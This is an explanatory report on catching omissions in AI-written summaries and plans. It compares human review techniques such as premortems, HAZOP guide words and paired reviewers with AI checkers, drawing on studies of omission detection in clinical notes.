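Suppose that the ward doctor lists 36 of the 40 facts that the family doctor needs and an AI system lists 35, with 32 facts on both lists. Seven facts are then on only one list, four on the doctor's and three on the AI's. A colleague checks these seven against the record and confirms them, which makes a combined list of 39. The remaining fact is on neither list, so comparing the lists can't reveal it, although the size of the overlap can help to estimate how many facts both have missed.

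The colleague has to decide whether each fact is in the record and whether the family doctor needs it. If the lists show who contributed each item, the colleague may defer to the AI, as the people classifying heart sounds did, or dismiss it, as the radiologists tended to. It is therefore better to remove the names. The researchers who tested Claude on six systematic reviews likewise used blinded adjudicators to decide which data were correct.

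The order of the steps matters too. If the AI's list is ready before the doctor starts, a busy doctor will be tempted to open it and add a few items. People who begin with an AI's suggestions may also make fewer corrections of their own. A form that reveals the AI's list only after the doctor submits theirs would prevent this.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers catches 30% of omissions, which is close to the share of serious problems that ordinary review of short AI text seems to catch. If their misses are independent, they both miss 49% of omissions (0.70 × 0.70), so together they catch 51%.

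The two doctors' misses are unlikely to be independent, because some omissions are harder to notice than others and doctors with the same training will probably overlook many of the same ones. If *m* is the share that each reviewer misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*). If each misses 70% and the correlation is 0.4, both miss 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 57%, so together they catch about 43%.

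| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.4 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 36% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |

Of every 100 omissions, the first reviewer finds 30. The second reviewer takes just as long and finds another 21 if the two reviewers' misses are independent, but only 13 if their misses have a correlation of 0.4.

Reviewers' catches can have a correlation of about 0.4 even when the reviewers work independently. Suppose that half of the omissions are fairly easy, and each reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each one, while the other half are so well hidden that nobody catches them. Each reviewer then catches 30% of all omissions on average. Two reviewers together catch 84% of the easy half, or 42% of the total, and a third raises that only to about 47%. Adding more reviewers who read the summary in the same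 way can never raise the total above 50%.

These figures assume that an omission counts as caught if either reviewer reports it. If the hospital acts only on omissions that both report, the catch rate falls to 9% if the reviewers' misses are independent, or about 17% if they have a correlation of 0.4. Both rates are worse than using one reviewer. A hospital that wants to limit false alarms should have someone look up each disputed item. If each reviewer independently flags 10% of complete summaries by mistake, together they will flag 19%. Most of these false alarms should be quick to settle when the reviewer has noted where the supposedly missing fact is in the record.

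The easiest way to get more from a second reviewer is to make the two reviews less alike. A second doctor who reads the same ward notes in the same order will probably miss the same things as the first. A pharmacist who starts from the drug chart, or a nurse who starts from the laboratory's list of pending tests, is more likely to catch them.

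## Questions that bring out missing considerations when there is no source to compare

Someone reviewing a plan or a recommendation may have no drug chart or other record to compare it with. Suppose a company with 600 employees asks an AI whether to replace its payroll software, and the AI writes a memo recommending a new system. The memo compares three products and their costs. It also includes a timetable, with the old system's contract ending on 31 March and the new system's first pay run on 28 April. Every statement is correct, but the memo leaves out what happens if that first pay run fails.

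This is an open-ended omission, so the finance director who reviews the memo won't find it by comparing the memo with the suppliers' quotes, and a standing checklist would help only if its author had foreseen the problem. Several techniques use questions to make someone more likely to think of it during the review.

A question can help people list more concerns without helping them find the one that matters. A director who lists 13 risks instead of 10 has gained little if the list still omits a failed pay run. Most experiments on these techniques counted reasons or measured confidence or bias, and very few checked whether people found a consideration that turned out to be important.

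### Considering the opposite

One technique is to ask whether the opposite conclusion could be right. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested a version of it in *Considering the Opposite* (1984) with students who supported or opposed the death penalty. The students read two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People tend to rate the study that supports their own view as the better research. Students did this less when they were told to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. Telling them to be objective and unbiased did not prevent it.

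That experiment measured how fairly people weighed the evidence they were given, not whether they noticed that evidence was missing. The question about the unseen side of a lawsuit is more relevant to omissions, and it more than halved the effect of reading only one side.

For the payroll memo, the director could use the technique in four steps:

1. Write the recommendation in one sentence, such as "Switch to the new payroll system in April."
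2. Write the opposite, such as "Keep the current system for another year."
3. Put the memo away and write down the three best reasons for the opposite.
4. Look for each reason in the memo and mark it present, partly present or absent.

The director might write that the current system has paid everyone on time for nine years, that the payroll team is busy in April, and that staff already know the current software. The first reason leads almost directly to the omission, because the new system has no such record at this company. But if all three reasons were about price, the director would miss the omission.

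### Imagining that the plan has already failed

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the *premortem*, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. After the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes on their own writing down every reason they can think of. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the team has recorded them all. Afterwards, the manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

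For the payroll memo, the director could say, "It is 29 April, and the new payroll system has been a disaster. What happened?" A payroll clerk might write that the bank rejected the payment file and the company couldn't go back to the old system because its contract had ended.

In one of Klein's examples, nobody mentioned time constraints during a 90-minute meeting to start a research project. In the premortem, a senior executive blamed the imaginary failure on too little time to prepare a business case before an upcoming company review, and the project manager changed the plan. In another session, a team member who had said nothing in that project's first meeting pointed out that some military software would take hours to run on laptops in the field. These are success stories, so they show that a premortem can reveal a serious omission but not how often it does.

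#### The 30% figure

Articles about premortems often cite a figure of 30% from a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington on *prospective hindsight*, which means imagining that a future event has already happened. Klein wrote that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. The Alliance for Decision Education turned this into a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes.

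Collins says in *The premortem* that neither version is right. The 1989 study found that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. At that rate, someone who would have listed 10 reasons for a payroll failure would list about 13, and any number of them could be irrelevant.

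#### Tests of confidence and of the risks people find

Several later experiments measured confidence. Collins describes one by Veinott and colleagues (2010), in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or listing only its cons.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) had 53 students evaluate a plan for responding to a possible security breach at their university. Confidence fell more among students who imagined failure than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, people working alone and in groups did not differ significantly, which is mildly encouraging for a director who has to review the memo alone. Lower confidence could make a reviewer look harder, but neither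 experiment shows what the reviewer would find.

*How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, 2018) reports a much more useful test comparing premortems with brainstorming. As Collins describes it, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. They had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, and counted it as a "quality" risk only if it scored above 70 on both. Premortem teams found significantly more quality risks than brainstorming teams.

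The scenario was based on a real project whose planners had missed some serious risks. The panel checked which teams named those risks, and the premortem teams again did better. This is close to a catch rate for open-ended omissions, because the researchers knew what the original planners had overlooked. But 101 people in teams of that size make only about 17 to 25 teams, so it is uncertain how large the benefit is. The teams were also reviewing a plan in their own field, so a finance director who has never run a payroll might do worse.

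### Finding someone who disagrees

Everyone in a premortem pretends that the plan has failed. A company could instead assign one person to argue against the memo, a role known as *devil's advocate*. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared this role with authentic dissent, in which the person really holds the opposing view, and found that authentic dissent led other people to produce more and better solutions. In related work from the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of further arguments for the view they already held.

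These experiments measured people's thoughts and solutions, not whether they found something missing from a document. It is still worth looking for a real dissenter, who may already know about the omission. When the team member in Klein's example raised the problem with the laptops, it turned out that the software's developers had already created a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

The finance director should therefore ask who would have to deal with the consequences if the April switch went badly. The payroll clerk, who would answer calls from 600 unpaid employees, is a better choice than a colleague in marketing who is good at debating. The director could send the clerk the memo and ask for written objections before giving any opinion of it. If nobody objects, the director can quickly assign a devil's advocate, but a weak case from someone who agrees with the memo is poor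 evidence that the memo is complete.

### Guide words from hazard analysis

Engineers have a more mechanical way to generate questions. The chemical company ICI developed the *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team divides a plant into parts, states what each part should do, and then applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For a pipe, "no" becomes "no flow", and the team asks what could stop the flow, what would happen next, and what protection the plant has.

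The same method works on a step in a plan. The director could start with the statement "On 28 April, the new system pays all 600 employees the correct amount" and go through the guide words:

| Guide word | What it would mean here | In the memo? |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nobody gets paid | Absent |
| More | Some people get their pay twice | Absent |
| Less | Overtime is missing | Present, as a test in March |
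| Part of | Office staff get paid but warehouse staff don't | Absent |
| As well as | Former employees also get paid | Present, as a check of the staff list |
| Late | The money arrives after the weekend | Absent |
| Other than | Money goes to out-of-date bank accounts | Partly present, with no date for checking the accounts |

The first guide word prompts the question that reveals the omission. The question is obvious once written down, but without the guide word the director would have to be suspicious already to think of it.

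The main drawback is the number of questions. If the memo's timetable has 11 steps, seven guide words produce 77 combinations. At a minute each, they would take well over an hour, and many of the answers will be trivial. It makes more sense to apply them only to the two or three steps whose failure would do the most harm. But a director who chose badly and examined only staff training and data transfer might never ask about the pay run.

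Guide words also can't reveal a step that nobody has included. If the company has to consult a trade union before changing how it pays people, and the timetable omits this, reviewers have no row to apply the guide words to. HAZOP's reputation comes mainly from long use in industry, where teams examine plant drawings that are much more detailed than a two-page memo.

### Comparing explanations

An analysis can omit an explanation because nobody considered it. Richards Heuer developed *analysis of competing hypotheses* to help intelligence analysts avoid this. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst should favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

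Suppose the payroll memo blames the old software for about 30 pay errors a month. The director adds two other explanations and fills in the table:

| Evidence | Old software | Late timesheets | Wrong pay rates on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most errors are in two departments | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Errors fall in months without overtime | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| Employees report errors after pay day | Fits | Fits | Fits |

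The third row does not help because it fits every explanation. The first row is evidence against blaming the software, which all departments use. Nothing so far rules out late timesheets as the cause, and a new system would not make managers submit them on time. The memo therefore omits an explanation that weakens its case. But this table would not help the director think of the failed pay run, which is a possible consequence of the decision rather than an explanation of the errors.

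Trials of the method have had mixed results. Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among people with no professional experience of analysis. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested it with 50 intelligence analysts and found mixed evidence that it reduced the bias. The analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. In a related paper, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) reported that analysts using the method were better at judging how useful each piece of information was, but slightly less accurate in their final estimates.

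These trials measured how people weighed evidence, not whether they thought of a missing explanation. People can't use the table to weigh an explanation that nobody lists, and they may not notice that it is missing. *Managing Overconfidence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study in which hospitality managers, like the students with shortened fault trees, hardly allowed for causes that researchers had removed from a list.

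### Asking what an AI plan takes for granted

The most direct evidence on AI-written plans comes from Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who tested two kinds of question as forms of cognitive forcing. In an online experiment, 214 people completed five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, they saw a plan GPT-4o wrote and a draft based on it. They rated how ready the output was for use, did what their group required, rated it again and wrote feedback for the AI.

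| Group | People | What they did between the two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 60 | Clicked "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Chose a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it |
| What-if | 50 | Chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answered the assumptions question, then the what-if questions |

Three of the five plans had a planted error, and the drafts repeated it. One plan had an incorrect step, one lacked an essential step, and one had irrelevant extra steps. The researchers compared people's written feedback with these errors and counted accepting a flawed plan or draft as *overreliance*.

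Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect size, Cramér's V, was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be a gap of about 19 percentage points if about half of the responses in the two groups showed overreliance.

No other difference in overreliance was significant. None of the three question groups differed significantly from the control group, so this comparison doesn't show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing. Adding the what-if questions to the assumptions question produced no measurable benefit either.

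Even the one significant difference is uncertain. Its effect size of 0.19 is consistent with a test that treated 95 people's answers on three flawed plans as 285 independent results, although one person's answers are likely to resemble each other. Ghosh and colleagues also ran a regression on overall accuracy that allowed for this, but the results in their appendix go in the opposite direction, with adjusted accuracy of 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for the group asked both questions, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group.

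This is the reverse of the order in the main results, where the assumptions group was the most accurate. In the regression, people also did better on flawed plans than on sound ones, but the raw figures show the opposite. The most likely explanation is that the researchers swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. If so, the regression would support the main result, but the researchers need to resolve the contradiction before anyone relies on it.

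#### What it means for omissions

Only one of the three planted errors was an omission, the missing step in the plan for the council minutes. Ghosh and colleagues don't report how each group did on that task, so the experiment provides no catch rate for omissions. The experiment showed no sign that the questions made people reject good work. The control group rejected sound plans or drafts most often and the assumptions group least often, although these differences were not significant.

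The researchers suggest that assumptions are easier to examine because they are already part of each step, while a what-if question requires people to imagine a chain of consequences. That may be right, but the interface also made the assumptions question easier. For each step, GPT-4o had written a possible assumption and a wrong alternative, so people could choose between them instead of thinking of their own. Reviewers who have to come up with the assumptions themselves might do worse.

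People's opinions of the questions did not match the results. Those who answered both kinds of question rated them more helpful than did people who answered only the assumptions question (r = 0.17) or only the what-if questions (r = 0.10), though both effects were small. The paper's summary reports that users found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumptions question, but the ratings from these two groups did not differ significantly. In separate interviews, 12 people tried each kind of question and the control version. Six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if questions. An organisation that chose review questions by asking reviewers which they liked could easily choose the wrong ones.

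For the payroll memo, the director could ask what has to be true for each step in the timetable to be safe. "End the old system's contract on 31 March" is safe only if the new system works the first time. The memo gives no reason to believe it will and no alternative if it doesn't. A what-if question about the first pay run would reveal the same omission, and the experiment covered only writing tasks, so it is a weak reason to avoid what-if questions altogether. It is a better reason not to make every reviewer answer both kinds of question.

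### Warning reviewers about doubtful advice

Another approach is to show reviewers which outputs need more scrutiny. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 randomised trial, tested this with 72 physicians who had training in AI. They assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour based on the average rating from three other AI models.

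Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning against an expert rubric. Physicians who received the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The result is promising, but the true benefit could be quite small. Because physicians received the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, the trial can't show which of them helped.

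The trial's abstract doesn't describe any of the errors as an omission. The main result measured overall reasoning quality, so it doesn't show how often participants caught errors of any kind. An amber light on the payroll memo might make the director read it more carefully, but it wouldn't point to the pay run. The light would also appear only if the other AI models had rated the memo poorly, which depends on whether they can detect that something is missing.

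### Generic answers, invented objections and false confidence

People can answer any of these questions without helping the review. In a premortem on the payroll memo, one person might write "poor communication" and another "the supplier let us down", which could both be true of almost any project. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found a related pattern in four studies of 2,345 people who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failure were less confident, especially compared with people who imagined success, but they blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely to act to improve their results.

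A useful answer names an event, the people it would harm and what the company would have to do next. "The supplier let us down" could become "The bank rejects the payment file on 28 April, 600 people miss their pay, and we have no other way to pay them." The director can then check whether the memo includes another way to pay them.

Invented objections are harder to deal with when there is no source to check. If a reviewer claims that a hospital summary leaves out an allergy, a colleague can look it up, but there is nowhere to look up whether the payroll memo should discuss the supplier going bankrupt in its first month. Reviewers who have to list three missing considerations will probably list three even when the memo is complete, and the false-alarm rate will rise.

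Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that people in government can use premortems to water down a plan or drag out the process in a futile effort to minimise every risk. They also worry about leaks, so they have run premortems in a trusted group without a written record. That may encourage honesty, but it conflicts with a review in which someone must record each check before approval. The company could compromise by recording each objection and the decision about it, but not who raised it.

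Someone also has to decide which objections count. A reasonable test is whether the company would change its decision, budget or timetable because of the objection. If keeping the old system until the end of June costs $4,000, the risk of a failed pay run easily passes, because the company would pay that to protect a month's wages for 600 people. The risk of the supplier going bankrupt might justify a quick look at its accounts but not a new section in the memo. It's better if the person who applies the test didn't write the objections, since people may defend their own.

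Finally, the exercise can leave people more confident than they should be. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz (2004) studied 227 students taking a real exam. A few minutes before the exam, students who hadn't listed any reasons rated their likelihood of success at 7.0 on an 11-point scale. Those who had tried to list 12 reasons they might do badly rated it at 8.0, almost the same as the 8.2 from students who had listed 3 reasons they might do well. Sanna and Schwarz's explanation is that when people struggle to think of a twelfth reason for failure, they conclude that failure is unlikely.

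Asking for fewer reasons had the opposite effect. Four weeks before the exam, students who listed 3 reasons for doing badly rated their chances at 6.9, compared with 8.2 for those who listed none. In a review, though, the important omission might be someone's tenth idea. Four people who each list three reasons could produce up to 12 without anyone struggling, which is a good argument for involving the payroll clerk and the IT team as well as the director.

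Confidence can also return once people think of ways to fix the plan. In the H1N1 experiment, students who did the premortem lost the most confidence, but their confidence also rose the most after they thought of solutions. That rise is appropriate if the solutions are good and somebody adopts them. At the payroll company, the director should approve the memo only after it includes a way to pay everyone if the first run fails, the date by which the team will have tested that method, and the name of the person responsible.

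## Using AI to find what another AI left out

On current evidence, AI systems that check another AI's summary are good at finding wrong statements but poor at finding omissions. They do somewhat better when the check makes them go through the source fact by fact. Their appeal is that they can read a summary and its source in seconds, whereas lists, checklists and premortems all take up people's time.

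### Asking whether anything is missing

The most thorough test is *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, published in August 2026 by Fox and colleagues, who also counted the failures in 565 AI scribe notes. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with one planted error. In 298 pairs, the copy lacked a fact established in the consultation. In the other 202, the copy had something added or altered.

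The researchers took the facts from transcripts of the consultations because clinicians' existing notes were too unreliable to use as a reference. All 98 of the notes they audited had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript.

The researchers then tried eight simple checkers, each of which read the transcript and a note. The checkers differed in whether they looked only for unsupported statements or for missing information too, whether they answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether they were asked once or eight times. The main measure was how often a checker rated the flawed copy below the clean version, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.50. On this measure, the checkers got 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

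Even those figures overstate how well the checkers would work in practice, because someone reviewing real output has no clean version to compare it with. When the checkers had to judge one note at a time, the best one that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two of the yes-or-no checkers flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged about 32% of the clean notes.

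Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy. Three involved the ways the eight checkers differed, and these mostly made a checker flag more notes or fewer notes, whether or not the notes had omissions. The fourth was rewording the instructions. One checker's instructions stated that omissions were not errors, and deleting that line did not help. Telling the checker to report omissions raised its catch rate from 13.1% to 25.6% without raising its false-alarm rate, but that rate was already 12.1%, above the 10% maximum that the researchers considered usable.

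The fifth remedy was software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Its most promising prompt scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the notes used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on other notes. Anyone who tunes a checker should therefore keep some notes back for a final test.

### Why a gap is hard for a language model to find

A checker can compare an added sentence with the transcript, but a checker asked "Is anything missing?" has no particular thing to look up. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in a much simpler task. Fourteen language models received an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and had to identify the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code.

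A short conventional program could list the removed lines perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed lines and wrongly listed ones. The researchers also tested three of the models on texts where they had inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing any. These three scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86 on the code.

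Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism that gives more weight to some parts of a text than others when a model produces its next word. A model can give weight to an inserted line, but a deletion leaves no text to weight. To test this, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" in each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and two weaker models improved by about half.

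That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also indicated how many lines were missing and where. Reviewers can't use this remedy in a real review, because they would have to find the omissions before they could mark them.

Newer models are better at finding some kinds of omissions. The leaderboard in *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still has models from 2025 at the top, but *Croissant Tasks* (2026) describes a rerun of 3,278 examples with Claude 4 Sonnet. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)* lists scores that appear to come from this rerun, though it names the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores are 98.6 for poems, 100 for numbers, and either 44.7 or 23.4 for code, depending on the setup.

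If those scores are right, finding a missing line of verse is no longer very hard. But a poem and its copy are identical apart from the missing lines, whereas a hospital summary leaves out most of the record on purpose and rewords the rest. Someone or something checking the summary therefore also has to decide which of the missing facts it should have included.

Independent work by Chen and colleagues supports the general pattern. The AI reviewer in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* could barely tell incomplete lists from complete ones, and on lists of synonyms it flagged complete lists more often than incomplete ones. It did better with wrongly included items, which it detected at a rate 30 percentage points above its false-alarm rate.

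The same experiments suggest that checking items one at a time reduces omissions. Models left out many words when they had to pick out every one that fitted a rule, such as "contains a double letter", but did almost perfectly when they could write the rule as a short program and run it on each word. GPT-5.1 also improved from 0.67 to 0.98 (where 1 is perfect) when it could reason before answering, probably because it could then consider the words one at a time. But reasoning didn't help GPT-5.1 write complete sets of software tests, for which no simple rule exists. "Everything the family doctor needs" isn't a simple rule either, so going through a record item by item should help a checker without making it reliable.

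### Making the checker list the facts first

Fox and colleagues found roughly that. They tested two ways of having an AI system trace an expectation list into a summary, as a person would.

The first was a pipeline of separate AI calls. One call extracted the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another removed weak or duplicate facts and graded the remaining 38 or so by severity. The pipeline then checked whether each fact was in the note, and flagged the note if any critical fact was missing.

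The other was a single prompt that told the model to list the facts and then check each one. The prompt-rewriting software had produced it earlier, but it had seemed useless because the researchers had given the model almost no room to reason, and it worked once they gave the model more. They ran it three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two runs scored it below 10 out of 10.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
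|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation from the transcript | A score below 10 |
| Measured cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

These catch rates are shares of notes, each of which had one planted omission. They are much better than the results of simply asking, but the single prompt still missed nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes. Physicians caught a similar share of the serious problems in short AI drafts, about one-third, but the tasks were too different for a proper comparison.

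Most of the improvement came from answering about each fact separately. An ordinary checker that was given the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score achieved only about a third of the improvement. In the peer review trials, too, answering each item seemed to matter more than having the list.

The way the pipeline combined its answers also affected how many omissions it caught. Clean notes contained an average of 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, so a threshold on the average could hardly separate them. On one set of notes, using the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% with the same answers and the same false-alarm rate. A dashboard that reports a summary as "93% complete" would therefore hide most of what the checker had found.

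#### Where the method fails

Both versions do badly when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. Of the 57 such notes in the test set, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. In nearly all of them, the fact was under a different heading, as when a pending blood culture appears in the account of day five but not under "Follow-up". A checker might catch more of these omissions if it looked for each fact in a particular section, but nobody has tested that.

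The pipeline was also worse than the simple checkers at detecting added or altered content, because a false statement doesn't remove any listed fact. An organisation that uses it needs another check for commission errors.

There are reasons to be cautious about the results. The authors work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, and they designed the pipeline themselves. They chose both rules for flagging notes after seeing some of the results. They report that a physician sided with the pipeline in all ten cases where it disagreed with the best simple checker, but the physician was one of the authors. They did release the prompts, test notes and judgements, which helps others check the results.

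The choice of model matters too. Most of the results come from one family of GPT models. A Gemini model given only one of the simple prompts caught about 20% of notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate below 4%, so the pipeline's advantage may shrink as models improve. The Gemini model was still much better at noticing added or altered content than omissions.

The most serious problem was false alarms on real notes. When Fox and colleagues tried both methods on 261 real notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline's catch rate rose to 51.7%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 22.4%. The single prompt had a catch rate of 85.1% and a false-alarm rate of 44.2%. Real notes leave out many small things, whereas the clean test notes included almost everything, so a threshold that suited the test notes was far too strict for real ones.

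Some of those false alarms may have been omissions that the earlier audit missed. Even so, a hospital couldn't use a checker that flags nearly half of its acceptable notes. With a new threshold set on the real notes, the single prompt caught 32.2%, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. No threshold has been shown to keep the pipeline's false-alarm rate below 10% on real notes.

### Learning what matters from old summaries

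A checker that lists facts has to judge which ones are important, and AI models often disagree with clinicians about that. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, instead tried to learn what is important from summaries that clinicians had already written. They trained a small model on the records and summaries of 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a record a clinician would cover in the summary.

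For a new AI-written summary, OmitEHR selects the 100 sentences in the record that a clinician would most likely have covered. A language model then checks whether the summary covers each one, and any that it doesn't cover become candidate omissions. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary.

Two clinicians independently reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries. They didn't know whether a candidate came from OmitEHR or from a comparison system in which a language model judged the importance of every sentence.

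| | OmitEHR | Language model judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
| Confirmed by both | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |
| Summaries with at least one omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The last row suggests that almost every summary lacked something that two clinicians considered important, but that figure may be too high. Each candidate came with an AI-written explanation of its context, and the researchers didn't include any false candidates to see whether the clinicians would reject them. So, as in the scribe audit, the clinicians' agreement with a flag isn't strong evidence that the flag is right.

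The two clinicians disagreed on 70 of the 141 candidates that at least one of them confirmed. Whether something counts as an omission is often a matter of judgement, and no checker can agree with both clinicians when they disagree.

Lin and colleagues measured how many of OmitEHR's flags were right, not how many omissions it missed. Counting missed omissions would have required clinicians to read every record in full, at about 580 sentences per admission. So 56.4% isn't the share of omissions OmitEHR caught, and it isn't comparable with the 36.9% for the single prompt.

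A model that learns from old summaries can also learn their omissions. If clinicians at a hospital have usually left out what a patient was worried about, the model will learn to treat summaries without those worries as complete, and it would overlook the same omissions as the staff. The hospital could compensate by always checking for a few kinds of facts that its summaries tend to lack.

### When the checker has no source

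Both of these methods rely on a transcript or a record. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI checkers on answers to patients' medical questions, where no document lists what the answer should contain. It is the closest of these studies to a search for open-ended omissions.

The researchers compared three models' verdicts with standards based on clinicians' judgements. The probability that a model would rate an incomplete answer below a complete one ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.50 is again no better than guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review 90% to 92% of all the answers, about as many as if they had picked answers at random.

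Even when an AI checker and a clinician both marked an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only about a quarter of the time. In one case, the clinician noticed that the answer didn't warn a pregnant patient about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the checker flagged the lack of any mention of pre-eclampsia or when to seek help. Someone who compared only the verdicts would have counted this as a success for the checker.

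DeLucia and colleagues also had the models write a checklist for each question and mark the answer against it. On the 540 answers where they tested this properly, the results were no better than chance. Listing the facts helped in the scribe experiments because the model could extract them from a transcript. Without a source, the model has to generate the missing consideration itself, and if the checklist leaves it out too, the check won't reveal the omission.

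For the payroll memo, a second AI's opinion that the memo is complete is of very little use. It would be more useful to have the AI suggest several ways the April switch could fail, and let the director and the payroll clerk decide which ones matter. The AI might miss the failed pay run, but nobody would mistake its list for confirmation that the memo is complete.

### What a clean result is worth

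Suppose an organisation produces 1,000 AI summaries, 200 of which have an omission, and checks them all with the single prompt. If the prompt performs as it did on the test notes, it flags 36.9% of the 200 incomplete summaries, or about 74, and 6.2% of the 800 complete ones, or about 50. The total is about 123 flags (both counts are rounded up), of which about 60% are right.

The other 877 summaries come back clean, but 126 of them still have an omission. A clean result has therefore reduced the chance of an omission from 20% to about 14%. If *p* is the share of outputs with an omission, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of unflagged outputs that still have one is

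*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The same calculation for the other results gives:

| Checker | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Summaries flagged | Flags that are right | Unflagged summaries with an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, test notes | 36.9% | 6.2% | 123 | 60% | 14% |
| Pipeline, test notes | 24.6% | 2.7% | 71 | 69% | 16% |
| Single prompt, real notes, old threshold | 85.1% | 44.2% | 524 | 32% | 6% |
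| Single prompt, real notes, new threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% | 106 | 61% | 15% |

Only the checker in the third row makes a clean result much more reassuring, and it does so by flagging more than half of the summaries. A checker with a 6.2% false-alarm rate would need a catch rate of about 92% before fewer than 2% of the unflagged summaries had an omission. None of the methods Fox and colleagues tested comes close to that.

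If only 5% of the summaries had omissions to begin with, about 3% of the unflagged ones would still have one. That rate is much lower mostly because the AI that wrote the summaries left something out less often. About three-quarters of the summaries the checker flagged would have no omissions.

A flag is therefore more useful than the lack of one, because a flagged summary probably has an omission. If the flag specifies the missing fact, someone can check it in a minute. But even when a flag is correct, the summary may be missing other facts. If the checker flags the missing penicillin allergy in the hospital summary, the reviewer may add it and approve the summary without noticing that the instruction to stop the blood thinner is also missing.

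### What AI help does to the reviewer

The calculation so far leaves out the person who sees the checker's results and may search less carefully because of them. The most relevant evidence is an October 2026 study of how people judge AI behaviour and answers, although none of its tasks was a search for omissions.

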